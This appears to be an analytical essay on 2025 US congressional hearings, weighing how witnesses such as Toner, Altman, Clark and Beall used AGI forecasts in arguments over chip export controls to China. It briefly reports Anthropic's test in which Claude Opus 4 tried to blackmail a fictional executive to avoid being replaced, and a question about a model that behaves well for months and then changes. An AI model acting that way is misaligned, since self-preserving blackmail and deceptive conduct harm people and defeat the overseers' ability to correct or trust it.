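Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's choice to run BIS as under secretary for industry and security, appeared before Senate Banking on February 27, 2025. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, sent him questions in advance and asked him to come ready to answer them. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that both parties broadly supported giving BIS the power it needed. She also accused Trump of using his office for personal gain and appointing people with conflicts of interest, and she asked Kessler to assure her that he would reject that approach. These integrity concerns apply to any license decision, regardless of the chip's use or when AGI might arrive. The letter predates the hearing, so it doesn't establish whether anyone raised AGI there. Kessler next gave Congress his views on chip controls in June, as head of the bureau.

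Landon Heid, nominated to succeed Thea Rozman Kendler as assistant secretary for export administration, appeared before the same committee on April 10. Warren asked him in writing how he would crack down on transshipment, in which a buyer in one country passes controlled goods on to another. Like Lutnick, Heid offered to study the matter, saying he intended to review licensing policies and "explore ways to address the problem" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Transshipment affects how well a control works and therefore how much delay it causes, but Heid did not estimate how many chips were reaching China this way.

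The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing for Paul Dabbar, the nominee for deputy secretary, on May 1 (*Nomination of Paul Dabbar, Nominee to Be Deputy Secretary*, 2025). The deputy is second in command of the department, including BIS. Lutnick had been in office for a little over two months by then. In her written questions to Dabbar, published in the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Cantwell complained that the department had been in "a state of chaos and disruption" since Lutnick's confirmation and that he was failing to honor commitments he had made to the committee.

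## Hearings from April to mid-June 2025

On consecutive days in May 2025, Helen Toner and Sam Altman gave Congress near-term forecasts of AGI. Toner also defended chip controls on China, mainly by pointing to DeepSeek's shortage of chips. Altman wanted other countries to build on American chips, because the United States gains influence when they depend on its technology. Neither argument depends on when AGI arrives. Witnesses at three other hearings that spring discussed DeepSeek, electricity and Huawei.

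### House Science and House Energy and Commerce in April

A House Science subcommittee met on April 8 to discuss DeepSeek, whose R1 model had shaken investors in January. Three of the witnesses, Tim Fist, Gregory Allen and Adam Thierer, drew different lessons about export controls from the company's success. None of them gave a date for AGI in his written statement.

Fist works for the Institute for Progress, a research organization that studies innovation policy. Fist (2025) testified that DeepSeek's best models were about eight months behind the leading American ones. He called export controls the main, "and perhaps only", obstacle to China matching the United States in AI, and cited DeepSeek's founder, who had said the company lacked high-end chips, not money. But Fist did not think controls were enough, and he spent most of his statement on research, energy and talent.

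Fist also estimated that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the equivalent of about 2,000 Nvidia H800s running for three months, while a comparable American model from eight months earlier would have needed about 20,000. He noted that the cost of reaching a given level of performance normally falls about fourfold a year. Over eight months, that trend would cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, so DeepSeek's engineers seem to have beaten it considerably. Such efficiency weakens chip controls because developers can do more with the chips they have. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can apply them to many more chips.

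Fist asked the government to get better at forecasting but offered no forecast himself. He said DeepSeek had surprised Washington, as Huawei's phone had in 2023, even though DeepSeek's research was public. He proposed a team of people with experience building the largest models, perhaps at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The team would predict what unreleased models could do and help set the technical limits in export controls.

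Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, explained why the company had been able to buy H800s. Allen, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that officials had expected Nvidia to need several years to design a chip that complied with the October 2022 rule. Nvidia instead took finished A100 chips and blew fuses on them to slow their connections, which created the legal A800. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 were undermining the policy. BIS closed the gap in October 2023, a ten-month delay that is more than a quarter of the time remaining for someone who expects AGI in three years.

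Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, told the subcommittee that China had caught up with surprising speed and that the United States would not "bottle up" Chinese AI with trade restrictions. He wanted the United States to race ahead instead, with open-source models, more energy, skilled immigration and a moratorium on state AI laws. The only deadline in his statement was the Chinese government's target of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, which China could meet or miss whether or not anyone builds AGI.

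Zoe Lofgren, the full committee's senior Democrat, took a position close to Fist's, calling targeted export controls necessary but insufficient. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025) summarizes members' questions to Thierer. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked about state AI laws, and others asked about Chinese students, data collection and the balance between safety and innovation. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, came closest to raising timelines when he asked whether China had already passed the United States. Thierer replied that the gap had closed rapidly since the release of ChatGPT.

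The next day the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, at a hearing about the electricity that AI will need. Schmidt said data centers would probably need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. He also warned that if China reached superintelligence first, the balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict. This conditional claim supported his request for more power plants, but it would have supported chip controls equally well. Someone who expects superintelligence soon has reason to care about both, because a shortage of electricity would slow American developers and a shortage of chips slows Chinese ones.

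### Toner's conditional argument

Toner testified on May 7 at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on protecting American AI companies' trade secrets. In her written testimony for CSET, the Georgetown University research center where she works, she defined AGI as AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. She said that the leading companies' chief executives expected to reach it within two to five years, and that top researchers inside and outside those companies agreed. Mark Beall described this view to the Select Committee in June as the "San Francisco consensus."

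Toner had given senators a wider range in September 2024, but she was then describing the views of people throughout the companies, so the two statements don't show how much opinion had changed. The range of two to five years combines forecasts of AGI by Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with Dario Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which is a higher standard than Toner's definition.

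Toner did not ask the subcommittee to accept these dates. Her argument ran as follows:

1. The leading companies are trying to build AGI, and they plan to go on to superintelligence.
2. Their chief executives expect AGI within two to five years.
3. The executives may be too optimistic about the date.
4. AI at that level would still reshape the economy, upend the political system and transform the international order.
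5. In the meantime, AI is predictably becoming more capable and more important strategically.
6. The government therefore has a national security interest in protecting the companies' trade secrets, and in understanding and monitoring what they build.

The executives' forecast makes the matter sound urgent, but Toner's conclusion does not depend on it. The objection that people who run AI companies have reasons to exaggerate therefore does not undermine her argument. She still has to assume that AGI is possible and that measures taken in 2025 would help when it came. The second assumption is fairly safe for monitoring. If AGI took fifteen years, a government that had started early would have trained staff and learned what to look for. Protecting a particular training method for that long would be much less useful, since other researchers would probably have rediscovered or replaced it. Toner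 can still justify protecting secrets now by citing the growing strategic importance of AI before AGI.

The argument is harder to extend to chip controls, because the delay they cause may end long before AGI arrives. A supporter could answer that even a one-in-five chance of AGI during the delay justifies the lost sales. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on the timeline again, through the probability that AGI arrives during the delay.

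Toner defended chip controls at the hearing with evidence about their effects. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*, she called access to advanced chips the "biggest advantage" the United States had over China. She said that DeepSeek had trained its model on chips it bought before BIS closed the 2023 gap, and that it could no longer buy such chips. She also wanted stricter enforcement of controls on chipmaking equipment, which she thought people often neglected.

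Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the same subcommittee that export controls had been "utterly" futile. He said China kept advancing through loopholes, subsidies and purchases in third countries, while American companies lost markets. He and Toner agreed that China could get around the controls to some extent, but disagreed about how much further it would have advanced without them. Toner was probably too confident that DeepSeek could no longer get such chips. A month earlier, Allen had testified that, according to industry sources, large H100 smuggling operations had been running since early 2024.

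Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, tended to agree with Toner and said that export controls had helped the United States keep its edge. He suggested that, in return for powerful chips that the government denies to its enemies, companies must work with the government to protect what they build with them. This argument supported the cooperation on security that Toner wanted, but it did not depend on a two-to-five-year forecast.

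### The executives and the diffusion rule

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8 with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. A main subject was the diffusion rule and its limits on chip exports to most of the world. Ted Cruz, the chairman, said in his opening statement that President Trump had already confirmed plans to rescind the rule. The witnesses therefore mostly argued about what should replace it.

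The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), includes Altman's forecast in his written statement. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. He said OpenAI was now "confident" of reaching it during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He did not say how many fields or how complex the problems must be, so OpenAI could easily argue that it had met the deadline. His nearer predictions are easier to check. He said OpenAI would release tools for sophisticated software engineering in 2025, along with agents for everyday tasks such as making doctor's appointments. He thought AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in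 2026 and useful robots in 2027.

Altman's opening remarks did not include the AGI forecast. He set his script aside, talked about learning to program in his attic bedroom in St. Louis, and said that AI would be at least as big as the internet. None of the first ten senators to ask questions mentioned AGI. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked about *The Terminator* and then asked each witness to say in five words or less what the government should do to win the AI race, and Smith answered "More electricians."

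In his written statement, Altman used his expectations about AI to ask for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers, but he did not mention export controls. He also promoted OpenAI for Countries, a program under which foreign governments would get help with data centers and in return invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion American data center project. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked him what the race was about, Altman said he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to applications such as ChatGPT.

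Smith made the most specific request, asking the administration to drop the rule's numerical caps on chip shipments but keep its security standards for data centers, which were meant to stop chips from reaching China. The caps applied to countries including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates. Smith said the caps had signaled to some 120 nations that they could not count on American suppliers. He argued that no government would want to build critical infrastructure on that basis, and that China was already offering developing countries subsidized access to chips. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, so the caps would have limited its own expansion.

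Su and Intrator also wanted easier exports to friendly countries. Su asked for rules that were easy to follow and enforce, and warned that countries unable to get American chips would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time." Intrator wanted controls to target specific security risks and account for lost markets. All four executives led companies that stood to gain from the looser rules they sought on sales to third countries. None of them asked for permission to sell advanced chips to China during the opening statements or the questions from the first ten senators.

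Both parties' leaders on the committee were sympathetic. Cruz said that the rule would have handed key markets to China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, had joined him in urging the Biden administration not to adopt it. She wanted American chips to spread widely, as long as buyers kept them from being diverted to China and opened their markets to American cloud companies. She also warned the president not to bargain with export controls in trade talks.

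Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) contrasted the hearing with Altman's appearance two years earlier, when he had asked lawmakers to regulate AI. This time he told Cruz that requiring government approval before companies release models, as he believed Europe did, would be "disastrous." He still wanted some safety rules, but he had moved toward lighter regulation while predicting AGI within four years. Witnesses who expect AGI soon therefore do not necessarily ask for strict controls.

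### Market share and the date of AGI

Smith made the fullest argument from market share. He said that the main factor in the race would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and compared AI to mobile networks, where Huawei's subsidized equipment had become hard to replace. Su said that more users attract more developers, who improve the technology, which attracts still more users. On this view, a sale to Poland or India strengthens the American position for years, and a refusal gives a Chinese supplier the chance to start the same cycle.

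Someone who expects AGI soon might judge the same sale differently. If the country with the most computing power in 2028 is likely to reach AGI first, and if that lead is decisive, then who has more customers in 2035 matters less. Each chip sent abroad is one fewer for American developers, and China might gain access to it. This reasoning would favor caps even on friendly countries. But someone who expects AGI soon could also support exports if they help pay for American data centers, as Altman hoped foreign investment in Stargate would.

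Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If this continued, a developer left by a chip shortage with a tenth of a rival's computing power could run the same level of AI about a year later, assuming it learned the same techniques. A one-year delay would matter a lot if AGI will arrive by January 2029 and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, but much less in a contest for customers over several decades. Altman did not make this calculation, which covers the cost of running a model but not of developing a new one.

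Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, suggested that China was perhaps two to six months behind in language models and a couple of years behind in chips. He asked Sam Altman how that would affect the American lead as companies designed chips and models together. Altman answered that other countries would make great chips and models too, and that products people use every day gave a more durable advantage. He admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit", since OpenAI sells the most popular such product.

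The market-share argument also depends on how long foreign alternatives would take to mature. The executives were vague about this, and Su gave no estimate. If it takes two years, refusing to sell would quickly create a serious competitor, but if it takes ten, the United States could restrict sales for a while with little harm. There was also some disagreement about the goal of AI development. Smith said that the industry should not be trying to build machines that outperform people in all their current jobs. OpenAI, whose models Microsoft uses in its Copilot products, is trying to build something close to that, going by its charter's definition of AGI.

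### Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output

At a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on June 12, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. He expected most or all of them to go to companies in China. He also warned members against a false sense of security, saying that China was investing heavily in chip production and catching up quickly.

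The estimate weakens the market-share argument, at least for 2025. If nearly all of Huawei's chips stayed in China, few were left for the Swiss or Indian customers that Smith worried about losing. For comparison, CoreWeave alone was running more than 250,000 AI chips at the end of 2024, according to Intrator's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, and many were more powerful than Huawei's. Smith and Su could reply that they meant a longer period, in which Huawei would have time to expand.

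Allen had given House Science reasons to expect that expansion. Industry sources told him that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had bought unused American equipment from two Chinese companies that had obtained it by saying they would make only older kinds of chips. SMIC expected to be able to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 with its 7-nanometer technology, its most advanced in regular production. A wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips. Allen calculated that this would be enough for millions of Ascend chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, which he thought unlikely because Huawei also needed chips for phones and other equipment.

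Kessler's and Allen's numbers are compatible because Kessler estimated output for 2025, while Allen described what SMIC could do at full capacity from the end of that year. Kessler tied his estimate to China's progress in making chips, not to a forecast of AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2026 could have cited his figure of 200,000 as evidence that China would be short of chips when AGI arrived. Under Altman's deadline of January 2029, Huawei would have three more years to increase production, so the 2025 estimate would be a poor guide to China's chip supply.

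## The Select Committee hearing of 25 June 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the Select Committee on June 25, 2025 that powerful AI might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. That was about two years earlier than the deadline Sam Altman had given the Senate for AGI in May. Clark also asked Congress to strengthen chip controls on China. During questions, he returned to his timeline with four members but never cited it as a reason for the controls. He did so in September, in a written answer about Nvidia's H20 chip.

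The House Select Committee on the CCP called the hearing to examine how the United States could "outpace authoritarian regimes" in AI, according to its announcement, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Neither gave a year for AGI or superintelligence. Fourteen members asked questions during the session, which lasted an hour and forty minutes.

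### Clark's forecast and the questions that prompted it

Clark put the forecast on the first page of his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), and read it out almost word for word. He used Anthropic's comparison of powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" but gave no probability and no test for whether it had arrived. The forecast's wording, "could be buildable", also leaves open whether anyone would have built it by then.

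Clark offered no evidence for the date, though some figures in his addendum are relevant. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model, a skill that matters for AI research. Claude Sonnet 3.6, released in October 2024, achieved a median speedup of about 26%. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, achieved 200%, and an experienced engineer achieved 400%. Such fast progress over seven months makes a short timeline more believable, but this was only one task. Clark instead cited the results to show that DeepSeek's updated R1 was far behind, at 8.5%.

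The table shows where the timeline came up in the transcript published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

| Prompt | When Clark expected the AI | What he used the timeline for |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | "late 2026 or early 2027" | To say that America can build it but must deal with the risks |
| Darin LaHood, on blocking state AI laws | "the coming 18 months or so", by the end of 2026 | To ask for a federal framework |
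| Seth Moulton, on letting states regulate | "single-digit years" | To keep state laws available if Congress does not act |
| Jill Tokuda, on whether AI companies should pay for infrastructure | "several years" | To suggest a conversation about AI's effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so" |
| Ro Khanna, on a deadline for testing standards | The end of 2026 or early 2027 | To ask for agreed tests within a year |

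Clark sounded most certain with LaHood, an Illinois Republican. Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, and LaHood asked whether there was a middle ground. Clark replied that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built" and that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026. Half an hour earlier, he had said only that such AI could be buildable, and his time frame had extended into early 2027. He had not used the term "transformative" then. It usually refers to AI's effects on the world, which may come well after the technology is built.

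He was much vaguer with Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, saying "single-digit years", which could mean 2034. He nevertheless said it was hard to emphasize "how short the timeline is to act", and used this to argue that states should be able to regulate if Congress did not.

Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, had asked whether companies such as Anthropic should invest in the power grids and other systems they rely on. The three or four years in Clark's answer refer to when people would be discussing AI's effects on society, so they don't strictly contradict his forecast. If powerful AI arrived in early 2027, its effects might well be a pressing subject in 2028 or 2029. But someone who heard only this answer would have taken away a much later date for powerful AI than LaHood did.

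Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Clark thought it was too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on tests. When Khanna asked when that should happen, Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived. On that schedule, Congress would have had roughly six to nine months between the completion of the tests and the arrival of powerful AI to decide whether to make the tests mandatory and pass a law. Khanna did not press him on this.

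LaHood, Moulton and Khanna all asked about domestic regulation. William Saunders and Helen Toner had similarly used their forecasts before the Senate in 2024 to argue for scrutiny of American companies.

### What the case for chip controls rested on

Clark's first recommendation in his opening statement was to maintain and strengthen controls on selling advanced chips to China. "This all runs through compute," he added. He presented it as a response to two risks he had just described: people could misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons, and AI could act in ways its developers did not intend. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Clark said that Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China.

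Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked Clark whether the United States should refuse to sell China its best chips, given China's military modernization and human rights abuses. Clark said the competition "fundamentally runs on compute" and that selling the chips would give China the tools to build powerful AI and harm American interests, but he did not say when that would happen. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, asked how the United States could restrict chips and still spread American technology. Clark wanted to stop direct sales to China and to require enough security at American-run data centers abroad that rivals could not use them unnoticed.

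Clark did give two estimates that could support an argument for export controls based on timing. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked how close China was to matching TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC uses. Clark said China was "multiple years" behind. If powerful AI was 18 months away, China would not be able to make comparable chips in time, and export controls could limit its supply throughout the period that mattered most. Neither man combined the two estimates to make this argument, which would also have had to account for the chips China already owned, smuggled or could rent in other countries.

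In the addendum to his written testimony, Clark wrote that the controls had limited China's ability to expand production of advanced AI chips "during a critical window in AI development." He did not say when this window opened or would close, or mention the forecast from his first page. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that controls would help the United States build "an enduring advantage", which suggests a benefit lasting well beyond 2027. He also feared that without strong controls, AI data centers could move overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had.

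The forecast may still have mattered to Clark's case, though he did not say so. Anthropic estimated that both versions of DeepSeek's R1 were about six months behind the best American models when they came out. They were also much more likely to help with dangerous requests: the updated R1 refused 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. But Clark later wrote that the R1 models could not do anything that created "materially new national security risks." His argument was therefore mostly about what later Chinese models would be able to do, and it is more urgent if those models are two years away than if they are twenty. On his figures, a Chinese developer six months behind would have powerful AI by about the middle of 2027. He did not estimate how many months the controls would delay this.

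Clark first gave the date when he expected very powerful AI as a reason for controls in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), dated September 10. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, had asked which loopholes were the most urgent to close. By then BIS had approved sales of the H20 to China. Clark objected that these sales would speed up China's AI work "during the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge."

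This is a better argument than the one about an undated window, because H20s that Chinese companies bought in 2025 could be running in their data centers by 2026. If powerful AI were due in 2040, those chips would be obsolete long before then. But the date was one of several reasons Clark gave, and it came in the last sentence of his answer. The others did not depend on the forecast. He had already argued that the H20's fast memory made it especially good at inference, the work of running a trained model. He cited an estimate by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that it was about twice as fast at inference as Huawei's Ascend 910C and 20% faster than the banned H100. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model after trying to train it on Huawei chips.

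Clark also cited market share as a reason not to sell chips to China. He warned that Chinese cloud companies would use the H20s to offer Chinese AI services around the world. Microsoft and AMD executives had told the Senate in May that market share was a reason to sell chips abroad. The two positions are compatible if the United States sells chips to Poland or India but not to China.

Moulton separately asked how the United States could establish international rules for military AI, and Clark again put export controls first. He said they would preserve America's lead and its "bargaining position" in such negotiations. This argument depends on the United States staying ahead throughout the negotiations, whenever powerful AI arrives.

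### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. One, which he called the race for commercial dominance, was a familiar contest for economic, military and political advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it.

Beall (2025) wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. At the hearing he left out both statements, proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, and said that nobody knew the timelines. He later told Moulton that superintelligence was a theoretical technology that could come about "in the next several years", which is too vague to check.

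The case for chip controls is clearer in the commercial race, where slowing a competitor improves America's position, than in the superintelligence race. If American superintelligence would also be dangerous, keeping chips from China removes only one of the places where a disaster could start. Beall told LaHood that what mattered was each country's speed relative to the other, and that the United States could slow China down and "maintain that delta." This suggests that controls could still help, because a country with a secure lead has more time to work on safety. But it might not use the time that way, and Beall also wanted to speed up American AI through deregulation.

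Beall discussed chip controls repeatedly at the hearing, though his written statement did not mention them. He cited an estimate by two research organizations that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. When Moolenaar asked about his Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks, Beall called it "absolutely instrumental."

Beall made his most useful point about timing in reply to Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican who had asked about espionage. He said that export controls always take effect late. The government issued its chip rules in 2022 but took a long time to enforce them, and chips kept reaching China in the meantime. Beall concluded that Congress should act quickly. But if powerful AI was 18 months away, as Clark had forecast, and a new rule took two or three years to work properly, most of its benefit would come too late. Together,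 the two claims were a reason to prefer measures that work at once, such as refusing licenses for particular chips or enforcing existing rules, but nobody at the hearing drew this conclusion.

Beall recommended two measures to Hinson. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services, which he said they were already doing. He also wanted Congress to decide when a model was too dangerous for its developer to publish. He said open releases and chip controls were "working at cross purposes" because Chinese companies could download the weights of an open American model and run it on chips they already had.

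Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall chose automated AI research, the point at which an AGI-level system could "build itself and build its successors." This red line is an event, so a government could prepare for it without agreeing on a year. To use it for chip policy, the US government would need to know what was happening inside Chinese laboratories. Clark had just told Moran that American intelligence agencies urgently needed more resources to find that out. Beall proposed that the government test AI systems and train its staff, but he did not say what should happen to chip controls if China crossed the line.

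### Mahnken's doubts about prediction

Mahnken wrote in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop, when and how people would adopt it, and what effects it would have. He called this a fundamental point. He expected the competition with China to shape world politics for "coming years and decades", and he wanted policies that would sustain an American advantage over that period.

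Mahnken spoke before Clark and never directly disputed Clark's date, but after hearing it he twice returned to the subject of uncertainty. He told Moulton that an international agreement was far off because AI's course was so unclear. He told Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, that the United States and China were both making bets, and that China's military was betting that AI could find the best way to take Taiwan. Mahnken worried that Chinese leaders might wrongly believe AI had found it and start a war.

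If he was right about prediction, Congress should not have put much trust in the late 2026 forecast, but it should not have assumed that powerful AI was decades away either. He supported chip controls anyway. His first job in defense had been on export controls, and he called them extremely important but insufficient, because China would improve over time. He said controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because a small group of people held the well-defined materials and knowledge involved, but that North Korea and Iran had still eventually reached or passed the threshold of having a weapon. Advanced chips resemble nuclear materials more than AI software does, since only a few companies can make them.

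Moran asked what the United States had to do that it was not doing, and Mahnken answered that the government should try to slow China down. He considered this worthwhile in any long competition, provided that the United States also moved forward, so his argument does not depend on Clark's date.

### What members asked

Four of the fourteen questioners mentioned AGI or superintelligence, compared with one of 26 at Howard Lutnick's confirmation hearing in January. Krishnamoorthi did so in his opening statement, after playing a film clip that he said showed a rogue AI army from *The Matrix*. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with laws that apply to people. He also said nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until "we know it is safe". He had not yet introduced the bill when a supporter asked readers to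 help with it in *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure that AGI has human values. A ban on releasing unsafe systems would also fail to address the danger if, as Beall feared, it begins when an AI starts designing its successors inside a laboratory. Krishnamoorthi did not connect the bill to chips. He based his argument about Nvidia on DeepSeek's use of its chips and on a chart showing that Nvidia's revenue kept rising after the government imposed controls.

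Torres treated superintelligence as the goal of the competition. He said the first country to build it would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century" and called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Clark thought the comparison was partly wrong, because private companies had created the most advanced AI, but he agreed that energy and computing power needed to stay in the United States. After several questions about electricity, Torres asked whether the 2022 chip controls had been flawed because they let China buy chips with less computing power but more memory bandwidth. Clark replied that Commerce needed more technical staff. Torres did not connect the flaw to the race he had described, although such a loophole matters more if superintelligence is close.

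Tokuda asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of an advanced system, and whether any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AGI. She had run out of time, so she requested written replies, but Clark's written answers respond only to Moulton and Stevens. Tokuda did not make the argument herself, but her fear, if justified, is a reason for chip controls whatever China's intentions, since a developer with too few chips is less likely to build something it can't control.

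Moran predicted that AI would "soon" be able to conduct its own research and development, and asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping it from China. In July 2026, he and Rep. Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

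Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make in "the AGI world", but he was more concerned about the blackmail experiment. Clark told him not to worry because American companies do such research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a model for this. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

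Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He worried about building data centers abroad and about safety rules slowing the country down. Clark compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which had helped sell cars, and saw no tradeoff between safety and speed so far. Mahnken thought too much emphasis on safety could certainly slow the country down.

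Most of the remaining questions were about AI's present uses and what it needs. André Carson asked about propaganda, Shontel Brown and Khanna about jobs, and Hinson about keeping technology from Beijing without hurting allies. Torres and Moran wanted more electricity. Before the hearing, Clark had told Semafor (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025) that China was well placed to supply power for large amounts of compute. When Moran asked him what the United States most needed to do but was not doing, he chose power, and said the industry needed 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2027. That deadline matches his forecast much more closely than anything he asked for on chips. Chip controls were already in place, so his answer does not mean that he thought them unimportant.

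No member challenged the date or asked Clark how likely it was, what evidence he had, or how anyone would recognize a country of geniuses in a data center. Hinson came closest to questioning his motives when she asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest among staff who had worked for the Biden administration or the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but she did not ask about the company's commercial interests. Anthropic could gain from controls that kept chips away from China, because it competes with Chinese developers and buys large numbers of AI chips. Clark had told Krishnamoorthi that the leading companies kept underestimating how many they needed. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not prove that the forecast was insincere.

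Two days later Moolenaar sent the Commerce Department an eight-part plan for AI and chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's summary, *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), the plan would keep at least 51% of advanced American computing power in the United States, allow no more than 10% in countries that are not treaty allies, and require location checks on advanced chips. Moolenaar warned that AI "may soon" let terrorists make biological weapons without experts, and called such risks "present now and growing." The summary gives no date for AGI or powerful AI. Moolenaar had first announced the plan earlier in June, so the missing date doesn't show that he had considered Clark's forecast and rejected it.

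### How commentators judged the hearing

In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the members had shown an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable months earlier. He quoted Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Johnson, and thought there was substantive concern about safety despite the focus on beating China. He was cautious about how long it would last, since Congress had also seemed to wake up to the issue in 2023 and was now considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." Senators had already heard detailed warnings in July 2023 about losing control of AI, but at this hearing, which was about China, several members raised the subject themselves.

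Mowshowitz complained that much of the discussion assumed the important contest was between democracy and authoritarianism, and that speakers often equated winning with market share without explaining why. He liked Beall's distinction between the two races and praised his warning to Khanna, at the end of the hearing, that AI could leave people "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable."

His harshest criticism was of Clark. He appreciated the warning about the pace of progress but thought Clark held back how serious the situation was, especially in reassuring Dunn. He was exasperated by Clark's reply to Khanna on mandatory verification, which he thought should simply have been "yes." Clark had a reasonable point that the government can't enforce a test that doesn't exist. But Congress could have begun writing a requirement while experts designed the tests, and with powerful AI 18 months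 away there was little time to do one after the other.

Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on Johnson's exchange with Mahnken and quoted Clark on the need for a federal framework. Neither Fox Business nor Transformer mentioned the date in Clark's AI forecast.

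## Hearings from September to December 2025

Samuel Hammond, an economist, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that he leaned toward 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and he also asked for stronger chip controls. A week earlier, a White House official had described chip exports to senators as a way to win foreign customers. In December, four witnesses at a Senate hearing opposed selling advanced chips to China. One of them expected powerful AI before January 2029, and another doubted that AI was heading toward an AGI threshold.

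### The AI Action Plan at Senate Commerce

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the only witness at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on September 10. In July, the administration had published its AI Action Plan and an executive order promoting exports of the American AI "stack", which Kratsios said consists of chips, algorithms and applications. He said the United States had the best of all three, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). He wanted to spread them widely now, so that American products would already be in place when China could export its own chips.

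The deadline in this argument depends on Chinese factories rather than AGI. Ted Budd, who had asked Howard Lutnick about AGI in January, chaired the hearing. He asked Kratsios when Americans would regret it if other countries did not adopt American technology. Kratsios said the harm would be that foreign developers would build on Chinese models and chips, but he gave no year. Budd mentioned only China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

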